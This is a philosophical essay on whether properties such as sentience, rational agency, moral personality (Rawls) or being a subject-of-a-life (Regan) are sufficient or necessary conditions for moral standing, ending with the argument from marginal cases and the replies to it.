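# Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for Moral Standing, and the Possibility of Unknown Criteria

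## What moral standing is, and what a criterion of it claims

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, to any degree. Nearly everyone accepts that other people do, and most think dogs do too. There is less agreement about insects, human embryos, trees, rivers and machines, and disputes about farming, abortion, animal experiments and conservation often depend on which things have moral standing. Philosophers have usually tried to settle such cases by naming a property, such as the capacity to reason or to suffer, and a property used in this way is called a criterion of moral standing.

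A philosopher who calls a property a criterion of moral standing may mean that the property is enough for standing, or that nothing can have standing without it. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, separates the conceptual question of what standing is from the moral question of which features are necessary or sufficient for it, and the conceptual question has to come first.

Christine Korsgaard's *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* defines a creature as having moral standing when people making moral decisions should take what is good or bad for it into account, for its own sake. How much follows from this depends on the moral theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains. Utilitarians think the best act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and for them a being has standing if its interests count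 toward that total. Most other theorists think that standing creates reasons to act for the being's sake, which may conflict with maximizing total welfare, and that an agent who ignores those reasons wrongs that being as well as acting wrongly. On the non-utilitarian account, at least, these reasons apply to every moral agent. A father has a special duty not to kill his daughter because she is his. He also has a reason not to kill her that any other moral agent would share, human or not, and only this shared reason comes from her standing.

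### Usefulness, status, law and agency

People have good reasons to protect many things that may have no standing. If a man wrecks his neighbour's car, he wrongs the neighbour. In the terms of *What is sentience?*, he had a duty concerning the car but no duty to it. A tree on public land stores carbon, and that alone may be a reason not to cut it down, for the sake of whoever needs a stable climate. Van der Deijl makes the same point about radios and robot vacuum cleaners, and the chapter *Moral Status* extends it to sacred objects, which people have reason to protect for the sake of the believers who revere them. Kant thought animals lacked standing, yet he condemned cruelty to them because he believed cruel habits spread to the treatment of human beings. A reason to protect something shows that it has standing only if the reason holds for that thing's own sake. Usefulness is no evidence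 against standing, since a guide dog can be useful to her owner and also matter for her own sake.

Whether a being counts morally is easily confused with how much it counts. Kenneth Goodpaster separated the two questions in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978), which Attfield reprinted in *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008). Goodpaster used "considerability" for whether a being deserves any moral consideration and "significance" for the weight its claims carry when they conflict with the claims of others. Whether a tree deserves consideration is a different question from whether it deserves less than a dog, or a dog less than a human being. He saw no reason to expect one criterion to answer both. He also suspected that philosophers who begin with rights have skipped a step, because talk of rights gets its force from conflicts between parties who already count. He allowed that a person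 may owe consideration to more beings than she is psychologically able to attend to, and a criterion of considerability covers all of them.

Shelly Kagan uses the words "standing" and "status" for nearly the same distinction. As Sebo (2019) reports in a review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals*, to have standing is to count at all, while to have status is to count in a particular way or to a particular degree. Standing in this sense has no degrees, as *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) points out, although the status that comes with it may be very low. Nobody needs a justification for clipping a fingernail and throwing it away, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who did the same to a being with the lowest possible status would need one.

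Few authors keep to Kagan's usage. Many use "moral status" to mean standing itself. The use of "significance" is more confusing. Declan Smithies, a philosopher of mind, uses "moral significance" for mattering morally, even though a thing may matter in this sense only because of its effects on others. This is close to the opposite of what Goodpaster meant by the term.

Given this distinction, the claim that animals have standing does not by itself imply that eating meat is wrong. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) points out, that conclusion also requires a view about whether animals have rights, or about how to weigh their interests against everyone else's. Similarly, a stronger reason to save one being does not show that it has higher status. If death harms a person far more than it harms a rabbit, there is a stronger reason to save the person even if the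 two have equal status.

Legal standing is roughly the entitlement to bring a matter before a court. Christopher Stone's book *Should Trees Have Standing?* made the term familiar in environmental ethics, and Goodpaster treats "having standing" in morality as a legalistic way of putting his own question. Either legal or moral standing can exist without the other. A company can sue, though few people think that a company matters for its own sake, and courts have turned away people who clearly did matter. If a parliament gave a river legal standing for the benefit of the towns downstream, the river's moral standing would not change.

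Moral agency is also different from moral standing. A moral agent can owe duties, and a moral patient can be owed them. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, imagines walking past children in a playground and dogs in a park. Both are agents of a sort, since they play by rules, but a passer-by would hesitate to hold the children morally responsible and would not think of the dogs as moral agents. This is no reason to doubt that they are moral patients. Agents owe a great deal to a newborn, for example, even though it has no duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* distinguishes beings that can recognise moral claims from those that can suffer moral wrongs. Goodpaster complained that the criterion he called Kantian, on which only rational human persons deserve consideration, does little more than apply the requirements for being an agent to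 patients.

### Three claims about one property

Let P be any property and X any being. A criterion can take three logical forms:

- If X has P, then X has standing. P is a sufficient condition.
- If X has standing, then X has P. P is a necessary condition, and the claim is equivalent to "if X lacks P, X has no standing".
- X has standing if and only if X has P. P is both necessary and sufficient.

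Sentience is the most widely discussed candidate for P. Godfrey-Smith (2023) notes in *Boundaries of Consideration* that some writers use the word for the capacity to have any felt experience, and others only for experience that includes pleasure and pain. Here it has the narrower meaning, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In its full form, sentientism is the view that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for standing, though Chalmers points out in *Sentience and Moral Status* that weaker versions claim only that it is sufficient or only that it is necessary.

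The table shows how the three forms apply to five cases, assuming that adult humans, newborns and dogs are sentient and that oaks and thermostats are not. An oak's roots may grow towards water, but as far as we know, neither thirst nor any other conscious state causes this.

| Being | Sentient? | If sentience is sufficient | If sentience is necessary | If it is both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Has standing | Undecided | Has standing |
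| Newborn | Yes | Has standing | Undecided | Has standing |
| Dog | Yes | Has standing | Undecided | Has standing |
| Oak | No | Undecided | No standing | No standing |
| Thermostat | No | Undecided | No standing | No standing |

The entries for a merely necessary condition correctly leave even the adult human undecided, because someone who says only that nothing has standing without sentience has not yet said that anything has standing. A necessary condition can only exclude beings, while a sufficient condition can only admit them. John Rawls and Tom Regan both offered sufficient conditions, whereas Peter Singer and Joel Feinberg argued for necessary ones.

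"Undecided" means that the claim is compatible with either answer and supports neither. A philosopher who holds that sentience is sufficient can consistently add that the oak has no standing. She can also consistently add that it has standing because it has a good of its own, meaning that it can fare well or badly in a way that does not depend on anyone else's purposes. A thermostat seems to lack such a good, since what counts as its working well depends on what its makers and users want from it.

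The table's conclusions also depend on the facts in its second column. If botanists discovered that oaks feel pain, the sufficient condition would imply that the oak has moral standing, while the necessary condition would no longer rule this out but would not establish it. Two people who accept the same criterion can therefore still disagree about whether a particular being has moral standing.

Claims that different properties are sufficient for moral standing are compatible with one another. Kagan, for example, holds that sentience is sufficient and that agency, in the sense of setting and pursuing goals, is also sufficient. Claims of necessity are compatible too, though each new one may exclude more beings. But a claim that P is sufficient can conflict with a claim that Q is necessary, because they can both be true only if everything that has P also has Q. Goodpaster held that being alive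 is sufficient. If sentience is also necessary, then every living thing is sentient, including oaks. Anyone who denies that oaks are sentient has to reject one of the two claims.

### From "enough" to "nothing without it"

If sentience is enough for moral standing, it does not follow that an oak, which is not sentient, has no standing. Being a dog is enough to make something a mammal, but horses are mammals too. Inferring that the oak has no standing is an example of the most common mistake about criteria, which logicians call denying the antecedent. Jones encounters this mistake in the objection that singling out pain ignores trees, ecosystems and every other capacity that might matter. He replies that the claim about sentience does not make it the only morally relevant capacity. Sentience is enough to bring a being into the sphere of moral concern, but other things may be enough too.

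People often say "if" when they mean "if and only if", which makes it easy to mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. A doorkeeper who says "you can come in if you have a ticket" normally means that people without tickets can't come in, and listeners take it that way. Philosophers writing about moral standing also use "if" like this. Chalmers describes motivational sentientism as the view that a being has moral status "if it has motivating conscious states", and then objects that the view excludes conscious beings with no motivation. Read literally, the quoted condition is only sufficient, so it doesn't exclude them. His objection applies to the "only if" version, which is evidently the one he has in mind.

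Showing that a property is sufficient for moral standing and showing that it is necessary take separate arguments. William Frankena wrote that infants and animals can be treated rightly or wrongly just because they are capable of pleasure and suffering. That is a reason to think sentience is sufficient, but it doesn't settle whether trees have moral standing. Goodpaster, quoting him, applauded the sufficiency claim and said he could not see the reasons for thinking sentience necessary. To establish necessity, a philosopher has to show something about beings without the property, for instance that nothing can harm or benefit them in a way that matters morally. *What is sentience?* argues that sentience is necessary because a plant or machine contains no subject to care what happens to it, and sufficient because of what pain is like for the one who feels it.

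A philosopher can validly argue from sufficient conditions for moral standing to a necessary one only if she adds a premise. Suppose she lists sentience and agency as sufficient conditions. This leaves open whether a being with neither has standing. If she adds a completeness claim, which says that whatever meets none of the listed conditions has no standing, then a being has standing if and only if it is sentient or an agent. Neither property is necessary by itself, since a being might qualify through the other, but having at least one of them is. If the list had only one condition, that condition would be necessary.

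The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account on which a being has full moral status, the highest degree of moral status, if and only if it has sophisticated cognitive capacities or belongs to the human species. Without the "only if", a being that met neither condition could still have full moral status.

The completeness claim is by far the most ambitious part of such a theory. An argument that sentience or agency is enough for standing concerns only the beings that have it. The completeness claim concerns everything else, actual or possible, so even good arguments for every criterion on the list do not show that the list is complete.

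### Grounds and signs

A property may be sufficient for moral standing without being the reason anything has it. If sentience is sufficient, then so is being sentient and born on a Tuesday, but no one thinks the day of birth contributes anything. The ground of a being's standing is the property that gives it standing. Other properties may merely accompany the ground, and those that do so reliably are signs of it.

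Some philosophers who regard sentience as sufficient for moral standing explain why by appealing to interests or welfare. DeGrazia, in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, assumes that having interests is necessary and sufficient for moral status. Sentience is then sufficient because every sentient being has interests, but a conscious being with no pleasant or unpleasant experiences might have interests too. Chalmers finds it plausible that a being has standing because things can go well or badly for it. But people may recognise that a dog has standing well before they can explain why, and Chalmers often feels surer that a being has standing than that it has a welfare.

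Goodpaster's essay contains a more radical example. He suggested that pleasure and pain evolved because they help organisms stay alive, and quoted a comparison of pleasure with applause, which signals that a job has gone well but is not the job. Suppose he was right that life is the ground of standing and sentience is only a sign of it. Every sentient animal on Earth is alive, so "if it is sentient, it has standing" would still be true of animals. The oak would also have standing, because it is alive, even though it is not sentient. But a sentient machine that was not alive, which *What is sentience?* treats as possible in principle, would lack the ground of standing, so sentience would no longer guarantee standing. If sentience is itself the ground, the machine matters as surely as the dog does.

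Goodpaster offered the evolutionary point as a suggestion and said that it proved nothing, which seems right. Pain arose as a means of protecting life, but it may still matter in its own right to the animal that feels it.

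## Sufficient conditions that leave the question open: Rawls and Regan

The political philosopher John Rawls and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan each named a property that is enough to give a being a strong moral claim, and each wrote that he was not calling it necessary. The two properties are very different because Rawls was thinking of citizens and Regan of animals. Rawls did call his property necessary both before and after the book in which he left that question open.

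### Moral personality in *A Theory of Justice*

Rawls looked for principles of justice by imagining an agreement. In this "original position", people choose the rules for their shared institutions without knowing their own talents or social position, so nobody can tailor the rules to suit themselves. Rawls still had to say whom the rules protect, and he did so in section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He said the revised edition of 1999 has few changes after the fourth chapter, and section 77 is in the eighth.

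Rawls answers that "moral persons" have a claim to equal justice. A moral person has the capacity for a conception of the good, which Rawls understands as a rational plan of life, and for a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to apply and act on the principles of justice. He calls the capacity for moral personality a sufficient condition for equal justice and continues: "Whether moral personality is also a necessary condition I shall leave aside."

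Equal justice involves much more than moral standing, since it includes equal basic rights, and a being might matter for its own sake without having those. Anyone with a claim to equal justice does matter for her own sake, so a condition that is sufficient for equal justice is also sufficient for standing. But a condition that is necessary for equal justice may not be necessary for standing. Even if only beings with moral personality had a claim to equal justice, other beings could still have standing. Rawls evidently thought that some do, since he held that animals' capacity for pleasure and pain imposes duties of compassion.

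Rawls describes the condition as "not at all stringent". It covers any being with the capacity for moral personality, whether or not the being has developed it yet, mainly because most people believe infants have basic rights. But a human embryo will also ordinarily develop moral personality, so if potential is enough, embryos seem to have a claim to equal justice. Rawls does not discuss this consequence, which many of his readers would reject. He admits that people who permanently lack moral personality "may present a difficulty", but he does not examine their case and assumes that his account would survive it.

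A common objection to basing equality on a natural ability is that people have it to different degrees. Rawls replies by comparing such an ability to being inside a circle. The points inside a circle have different coordinates, but all are equally inside it. He calls being inside the circle a "range property". Moral personality works the same way if having it to a minimum degree is enough. A judge with a superb sense of justice and a neighbour with an ordinary one both reach the minimum, so they have the same basic rights and liberties, although the judge's greater skill may qualify her for office.

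Rawls thinks people overlook this simple point because they take a maximizing theory for granted. If the aim is to produce as much satisfaction as possible, differences in people's productive skills or capacity for satisfaction might justify giving them different rights. His own theory does not maximize anything, so he has no reason to look for such differences. He also rejects a purely procedural idea of equality, on which everyone gets the same treatment unless someone can justify a difference. Defenders of a caste system could pass that test by offering justifications, and the procedure does not settle which creatures it covers.

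The image of the circle can mislead by suggesting that beings outside the range have no claim to equal justice. A range property explains only why the beings within the range are equal. Rawls set aside the separate question of whether a being outside it might have a claim to equal justice on some other basis.

Rawls left the question open for practical reasons. He says that nearly all human beings have the capacity for a sense of justice, so little depends on the answer. He adds that even if the capacity were necessary, denying justice to people who lack it would be "unwise in practice" because it would put just institutions in too much danger. He does not explain the danger, but presumably officials with the power to decide who has a sense of justice would sometimes decide wrongly, and some would do so on purpose. The remark concerns policy, so a philosopher who was sure that moral personality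 is necessary could accept it without changing her theory.

Rawls is not entirely neutral on the question he says he is leaving aside. A few pages later he calls having or lacking the capacity for a sense of justice the only decisive contingency, which sounds like a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one. At the end of the section he repeats that he has not maintained that the capacity is necessary, but adds that people do not seem to owe strict justice to creatures without it. He acknowledges that "none of this is literally argument" and offers the account as the natural completion of his theory.

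### How Rawls's claim changed

Rawls stated his criterion in three works, and its logical form changed twice. The works are "The Sense of Justice" (1963), *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and "The Basic Liberties and Their Priority", a 1982 lecture that he republished in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

| Work | Property | What it is a condition for | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Sense of Justice" (1963) | Capacity for a sense of justice | A claim to the duty of justice | Necessary and sufficient |
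| *A Theory of Justice*, section 77 (1971) | Capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good | Equal justice | Sufficient; necessity left aside |
| "The Basic Liberties and Their Priority" (1982) | The same two capacities, now called the two moral powers | Full and equal membership of society, in questions of political justice | Necessary and sufficient |

At the start of the 1963 paper, Rawls says that people owe justice to beings with the capacity for a sense of justice, but he doesn't make clear whether they owe it only to those beings. He later says that the capacity is both necessary and sufficient, and argues for each claim separately. His argument for sufficiency depends on the original position. People in that position do not know how they have fared in the natural lottery, so superior gifts cannot qualify anyone to take part. A person only needs to be able to understand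 an agreement on principles and act on it, which anyone capable of a sense of justice can do.

Rawls concedes that it is harder to show that a sense of justice is necessary for being owed justice than that it is sufficient. People are reluctant to accept that it is necessary because this implies that some human beings might have no claim to justice, although he suspects they really resist the thought that any human being lacks the capacity. He argues that if a sense of justice is necessary, animals' lack of one would explain why people do not usually think they owe animals justice, even though they think cruelty to animals is wrong. He also argues that a being with a claim should be able to protest when others ignore it, and that a being with no sense of justice can be angry but cannot resent an injustice. Finally, he follows Kant in suggesting that a sense of justice is part of what gives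 persons a worth that a greater sum of happiness cannot override. If nobody had one, he thinks, there would be no objection to maximizing happiness.

These arguments are not strong. The explanatory argument assumes that animals have no claim to justice, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts this. The argument from complaint does not easily account for guardians, who often protest on behalf of those who cannot. Rawls replies that children will develop a sense of justice later, and that if someone complains on behalf of a being that will never develop one, any duty is owed to the person complaining. But a guardian who objects to how a hospital treats her ward is objecting to a wrong done to the ward. The Kantian argument shows at most that a sense of justice is one source of a special worth, and there may be others.

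In Section 77, Rawls does not repeat the case for necessity or say why he dropped it. He keeps the idea of reciprocity in the sentence "Those who can give justice are owed justice." Taken literally, this states only a sufficient condition.

By 1982 Rawls was again claiming necessity. In the lecture he takes the two moral powers as "the necessary and sufficient condition" for full and equal membership of society in questions of political justice. The condition is now narrower, since it determines only who counts as an equal citizen of a closed society whose members cooperate over a complete life. If being a citizen means taking part in a cooperative scheme, then a citizen must be able to cooperate. Rawls introduces the condition as a step in setting up the problem and does not argue that beings without the two powers lack every other kind of claim. He also assumes that citizens have realized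 the powers to the minimum degree, whereas section 77 required only the potential.

Summaries can easily miss these differences. Baldwin (2023) writes in *Rawls and Animal Moral Personality* that moral personality is "required" for justice in Rawls's theory. This fits Rawls's 1963 paper and, for political justice, his 1982 lecture, but it is stronger than anything he committed himself to in section 77.

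### Regan's subject-of-a-life

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, first published in 1983, Regan (2004) argues that some animals, like normal humans, are "subjects-of-a-life". Such an individual has a unified mental life. It sees and hears, believes and desires, remembers and anticipates, plans and intends, and what happens to it matters to it. Mary Anne Warren, in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position* (1987), reads Regan as also attributing emotion, the use of general concepts and some self-awareness to these animals.

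Regan holds that every subject-of-a-life has inherent value. He developed this idea in opposition to utilitarianism, which in his view treats individuals as receptacles for pleasure and other good things, so that a large enough gain to others can justify harming any one of them. Inherent value belongs to the individual and does not depend on the value of its experiences or on how happy, talented or useful it is. Individuals with inherent value have a right to respectful treatment, and the total benefit to others cannot justify harming them intentionally.

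In chapter 7 of the book, as Taylor summarizes it, Regan argues that all humans and animals that meet the criterion have equal inherent value. This resembles Rawls's circle, since subjects-of-a-life can differ widely in their abilities and still be equals. The utilitarian R. G. Frey objected that the life of someone with severe dementia is worth less than the life of a healthy adult. Regan answered that Frey was talking about how well a life is going, whereas inherent value is the value of the individual living it.

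In the 2004 preface, Regan describes the subject-of-a-life criterion as "a sufficient condition" for inherent value. He also treats being a mentally normal mammal at least a year old as sufficient for being a subject-of-a-life, and readers have confused the two conditions. He restricts his discussion to these mammals to avoid arguing about where subjects-of-a-life begin on the evolutionary scale. He calls this policy conservative because these animals are above the line wherever it falls.

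A hen is not a mammal, but she may well be a subject-of-a-life, depending on the facts about her mind. By 2004 Regan thought there was abundant reason to count birds and that fish might also qualify. He complained about a philosopher who had told readers that only mammals could be subjects-of-a-life. An oak almost certainly is not a subject-of-a-life, and the open question about it is the moral one of whether anything else could give it inherent value. According to Warren, Regan answers in chapter 7 that trees, rivers and even rocks may have inherent value although they are not sentient. He excludes species and ecosystems because he thinks only individuals can have it.

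### Reasons for claiming no more than sufficiency

Regan argues that because people have a right to respectful treatment and raccoons are like people in the ways that matter, raccoons have that right too. An ant's differences from people don't by themselves justify excluding it. That would require the further claim that only beings like people in these ways have the right, and no amount of evidence about people and raccoons would support that claim.

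The sufficiency claim is also less likely to be false. "If and only if" implies "if", so anything that refutes the sufficient condition also refutes the stronger claim, which can fail in other ways too. People who disagree about a great deal can also accept the sufficiency claim. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a Kantian will explain the moral standing of a competent adult differently, but they can agree that she has it without agreeing on why, or on whether trees have it. Regan chose his mammals for a similar reason, hoping to limit what he called "otherwise endless disputation". Rawls shows similar restraint about principles of justice in the 1982 lecture. He argues that the people in the original position would prefer his principles to the traditional alternatives, and says he need not show that they would prefer them to every alternative anyone might add.

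Excluding a being wrongly may also be a worse mistake than including one wrongly. People who give consideration to something without standing may waste some effort and forgo some benefits, whereas people who deny it to something with standing may do terrible things to it without noticing. Rawls's remark about withholding justice is similarly cautious, although the risk he mentions is to just institutions rather than to the people those institutions would fail. This difference in risk is a good reason to be slow to announce a necessary condition, but it is not evidence that a proposed condition is false. The comparison also becomes less one-sided as the claim at stake gets stronger. For example, mistakenly giving an animal the same right to life as a person could lead to a person's death if the two rights conflicted.

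### Objections to leaving cases open

Warren's most serious objection is that Regan's criterion offers little or no guidance about the vast majority of animals. Grown mammals are easy cases, but she also asks about fish, amphibians and reptiles, then spiders and octopuses, and eventually paramecia, single-celled organisms that swim about in search of food. This is a weakness by Regan's own standards, since he judges moral theories partly by their scope, as well as by their consistency, precision, simplicity and fit with considered moral beliefs.

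Warren would mind less if the criterion could be supplemented with principles for the other animals, but she thinks the theory rules this out. On her reading, everything has either the same inherent value as a person or none, so a spider has either a person's right to life or no right to life at all. She is correct that inherent value, as Regan defines it, is all or nothing. But this doesn't settle whether spiders have it, and by her own account Regan did not rule out inherent value even for rocks. The sufficient condition also allows spiders to have some lesser moral claim, such as a claim not to be hurt without a good reason. Regan can therefore answer that his criterion is compatible with the guidance Warren wants, though not that it provides any.

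Warren also doubts that a sharp line separates subjects-of-a-life from everything else, because self-awareness and anticipation probably come in degrees. Rawls similarly grants that moral personality is likely to be an especially vague concept. Vagueness is less of a problem for a condition that is only sufficient than for a division into two classes. Such a condition applies to animals that clearly have enough of the relevant capacities and leaves the status of frogs undecided, which is reasonable because we know so little about their minds.

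Critics can also object that when an author states only a sufficient condition, readers will assume that beings who fail it are excluded. The legal scholar Michael Dorf, in *Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience*, first writes that Regan makes being a subject-of-a-life the key to any moral consideration, and that an animal that feels pain but is not a subject-of-a-life therefore has no claim against unnecessary pain. He then acknowledges that Regan calls the criterion sufficient and not necessary. An author can reply that he is not responsible for misreadings, and he can guard against them by stating what he leaves open, as Rawls and Regan both did with limited success.

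The objection has more force when it concerns institutions. A philosopher can leave a being's moral standing undecided, but a court or a parliament has to decide how to treat it. A being with no recognised claim is usually treated like a being with no claim, so someone has to choose a default. Rawls proposed assuming that human beings always satisfy the condition. Regan suggested giving animals the benefit of the doubt, but Warren thinks nobody could fully follow that policy in a climate with mosquitoes and cockroaches. Both proposals add a rule for acting under uncertainty that doesn't follow from a sufficient condition.

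Dorf himself objects to what Regan says about babies. Regan's clear cases are at least a year old, and he treats newborns and late-term fetuses, at least for the sake of argument, as falling short of the criterion. He then offers a different reason for respecting them: doing so fosters a culture of respect for the rights of individuals. Dorf finds this troubling. He thinks infants clearly deserve moral consideration because they are sentient, which makes them "someones, not somethings". He adds that the appeal to culture muddles the debate about abortion, because a similar argument could condemn abortion at any stage.

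Dorf is right that preserving a culture of respect is the wrong kind of reason to protect an infant. It is a reason to protect her for the sake of everyone the culture protects, and it does not show that she matters for her own sake. But Regan could accept that sentience is sufficient for standing, so that a sentient newborn has standing whatever else is true of her, and keep his subject-of-a-life criterion as sufficient for inherent value. Dorf's objection shows that one condition does not cover every clear case. Regan never said that it did, so he can add another without withdrawing anything. If he had called his criterion necessary for standing, he would have to give it up. Rawls includes infants by counting potential, but Dorf would presumably dislike that too, because it bases a baby's claim on what she will become and ignores what she can feel now.

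If Regan added sentience to his list, he would have to decide whether it gives a being inherent value or only some lesser standing, and it is hard to see how he could. Warren's charge that inherent value is a mystery is strongest here. She says Regan defines it almost entirely by what it is not, and she asks why having certain kinds of experience should be evidence for it if it is completely independent of the value of an individual's experiences. Perhaps the answer is that a subject's life can go better or worse for it, but that is true of every sentient animal. If some natural property is the basis of inherent value, philosophers could explain why that property matters without appealing to inherent value. Warren also questions the step from inherent value to rights, since someone might think that a mountain is inherently valuable and still deny that it can have rights.

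Regan defends inherent value by arguing that the best moral theory, all things considered, needs it. He admits that a theory without it would be simpler. But he thinks that utilitarianism, which does without it, conflicts with moral beliefs that people keep after careful reflection, because it would allow sacrificing an individual whenever the total benefit was large enough. He does not claim to perceive inherent value, and he denies that anyone will be in a position to know that a moral theory is true. Warren replies that avoiding utilitarianism's problems is not reason enough to believe in inherent value if the idea creates equally serious problems.

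Regan's defence is adequate for the sufficient condition taken alone. People can have good reason to believe that every subject-of-a-life has a claim to respect before they can explain why, just as they can have good reason to believe that a dog has moral standing. But the defence does not help with the cases he left open, such as a newborn, a spider or an oak, because settling them requires knowing what inherent value depends on. If it depends only on having a life that can go well or badly for the one living it, and mosquitoes are sentient, then mosquitoes have the same right to respectful treatment as people. Warren would avoid this result by giving rights to all sentient animals and letting the strength of the rights vary. If inherent value depends on something richer, such as memory or a sense of the future, Regan has to explain why those capacities make the difference.

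Rawls can explain why he chose the capacities in his criterion, since a person needs them to agree on terms of cooperation and keep to them. That explanation covers justice among people who can cooperate. He did not think the contract theory could be naturally extended to animals and the rest of nature.

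## Animals, and the argument from humans who cannot reason

Unlike Rawls and Regan, who left the standing of many animals undecided, Kant thought that human beings have duties only to human beings, because only a rational agent can place anyone under a duty. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) explains what he meant by rationality. A cat chases a mouse because the mouse strikes it as something to chase. A rational agent who feels a similar pull can notice it, ask whether it gives her a good reason to act, and decide not to act on it. Korsgaard believes that only human beings can do this, though she treats the matter as an empirical question. If she is right and moral standing requires rational agency, no other animal has standing.

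### Duties among those who can bind themselves

Kant's argument depends on his claim that a person's duty to any subject "is moral constraint by that subject's will". On his view, moral laws bind people because rational beings make them for themselves and for one another, so a being that cannot help make the laws cannot use them to bind anyone. Korsgaard points out that Kant starts from animals' inability to obligate anyone, not from an assumption that their lives are worth little, and concludes that they are not ends in themselves (beings that nobody may treat as mere means).

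Contractarians reach a similar conclusion. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue*, Peter Carruthers describes morality as the rules that rational agents would agree on for dealing with one another. These agents choose in their own interests, so they protect themselves, and he sees no reason why they would give rights to anything else. David Gauthier's version is harsher. *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson 1999) describes it as the view that people accept moral limits only because doing so benefits them, and that beings that can make no serious threats or offers get little or no consideration. This could exclude many human beings too.

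Both arguments go from a premise about who makes the rules to a conclusion about whom the rules protect, and this step is doubtful. Laws against theft protect foreigners who had no vote on them. Korsgaard imagines a state in which only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone. A woman there did not help make the law, but she can still demand under it that a man stop silencing her. Delon, in *Relational nonhuman personhood*, makes a related point about duties owed to particular individuals. A being that cannot waive a claim or release anyone from a promise may still have claims, because not every claim arises from using such powers.

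Defenders of the necessity claim therefore need to explain why rational agents would make rules that protect only themselves. Gauthier can say that they have nothing to gain from protecting anyone who cannot benefit them in return. Rowlands (2009), in *Animal Rights*, argues that only Hobbesian contractarians can give this answer, because they hold that a contract binds people because each party gains by it. Kantian contractarians use the contract to work out what people's moral equality requires, so they cannot give this answer.

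### The argument from marginal cases

The best-known argument against the necessity claim starts from human beings who are not rational agents:

1. If rational agency is necessary for moral standing, then no being without it has standing.
2. Some human beings, including newborns and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, lack rational agency.
3. These human beings have moral standing.
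4. Therefore, rational agency is not necessary for moral standing.

Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases, a name many people find demeaning. In *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, Oscar Horta adds that the name encourages misunderstandings of what the argument proves.

The argument is valid, and its first premise only spells out what "necessary" means. The second premise is clearly true of newborns. Arneson quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that a full-grown horse or dog is far more rational than a week-old infant. The premise is harder to establish for disabled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that any human being has a disability that radical. Jeff McMahan replies that the brain develops gradually, so in some people development has very probably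 stopped before the relevant capacities appeared. Even if he is right, it is very hard to tell whether a particular person is one of them, especially if she does not speak.

The third premise requires only that these human beings have moral standing, whereas much of the literature asks whether they have full moral status. Someone who doubts that a newborn has an adult's right to life can still agree that it would be wrong, for the newborn's sake, to burn her.

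However, it does not follow from this conclusion that dogs have standing. If a sailing club drops its rule that members must own a boat, people without boats do not automatically become members. To show that dogs have standing, a philosopher needs a further argument that uses a sufficient condition, for example that sentience is sufficient for standing and that dogs are sentient.

The human cases provide some support for that condition. If someone asks what is wrong with burning a newborn, the obvious answer is that it would hurt her terribly. We can give this answer without mentioning her species or her future, and it applies equally to a dog. But a newborn is also human, has parents and will normally learn to reason, so we cannot tell from her standing alone which of her properties gives it to her.

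Some versions of the argument include the extra premise. Tanner (2011), in *The Argument from Marginal Cases*, argues that people are inconsistent if they deny animals standing for lacking rationality but grant it to humans who also lack it, and that either both groups are morally considerable or neither is. The charge of inconsistency is fair against anyone whose only reason for excluding animals is that they are not rational. But the both-or-neither conclusion follows only if no other difference between the groups matters, and Tanner's paper is about the objection that species is such a difference. The conclusion also allows that neither group has standing. Most people reject that option because they are sure that infants have standing, so the argument depends on that conviction.

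### Replies that protect all human beings

Most defenders of rational agency accept that infants and severely disabled people have standing, and look for a way to include them without also including animals. This usually means giving up the claim that only rational agents have standing, since a newborn who has standing because of her potential is not yet a rational agent. The defender must instead claim that nothing has standing unless it is a rational agent or has the right connection to rational agency. This broader condition needs its own defence, because a newborn cannot bind anyone, including herself.

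Potential for rational agency is the most natural connection to suggest. Joel Feinberg objected that the potential to have an attribute does not justify treating someone as if she already had it. A medical student is potentially a doctor, but she is not yet allowed to prescribe drugs. Potential also leaves out people who were never going to develop rational agency, unless it is defined so broadly that it covers many animals. Matthew Liao proposes the genetic basis for moral agency instead, which covers nearly all human beings but also nearly all embryos. Shelly Kagan suggests that it matters that a disabled person could have had typical human capacities. David DeGrazia accepts that such a person may have been unlucky, but asks why bad luck should confer moral status, since moral status is not compensation for misfortune.

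Other philosophers appeal to species. T. M. Scanlon includes any being of a kind that is normally capable of the relevant attitudes, whether or not the individual is. McMahan calls this "moral alchemy", because the characteristics of some individuals are supposed to determine how people must treat others who are different. Arneson imagines rational aliens who look like green slime. The fact that they are not human would not justify ignoring them, so being human is not necessary for standing, though it could still be sufficient. McMahan's objection is more damaging to the appeal to species, because it challenges the assumption that belonging to a kind counts at all.

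In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) gives a better version of this reply, because she rejects the second premise and so does not need a longer condition. She says an infant is a being at a certain stage of life, not a separate kind of being, and a person with dementia is a rational being who cannot function as she should. She thinks moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life, so a duty to a baby is a duty to the same individual who will later reason. This is persuasive about infants but less so about someone who will never reason, because it then depends entirely on the claim that she *should* have been able to. Korsgaard's reply defends the necessity claim against only one objection, and she rejects the claim herself.

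Another reply appeals to relationships. Scanlon writes that being "of human born" gives people a strong reason to grant someone the same status as other humans. McMahan answers that intelligent Martians would not have this reason, because they are not related to humans by birth. Moral standing gives reasons to every moral agent, so a reason that applies only to relatives or fellow humans is more like a father's special duty to his daughter than moral standing. If the relevant ties are family and affection, a disabled child could also lose her protection when her parents died. Horta argues that the overlap between species counts against appeals to special relations as well as appeals to typical human capacities.

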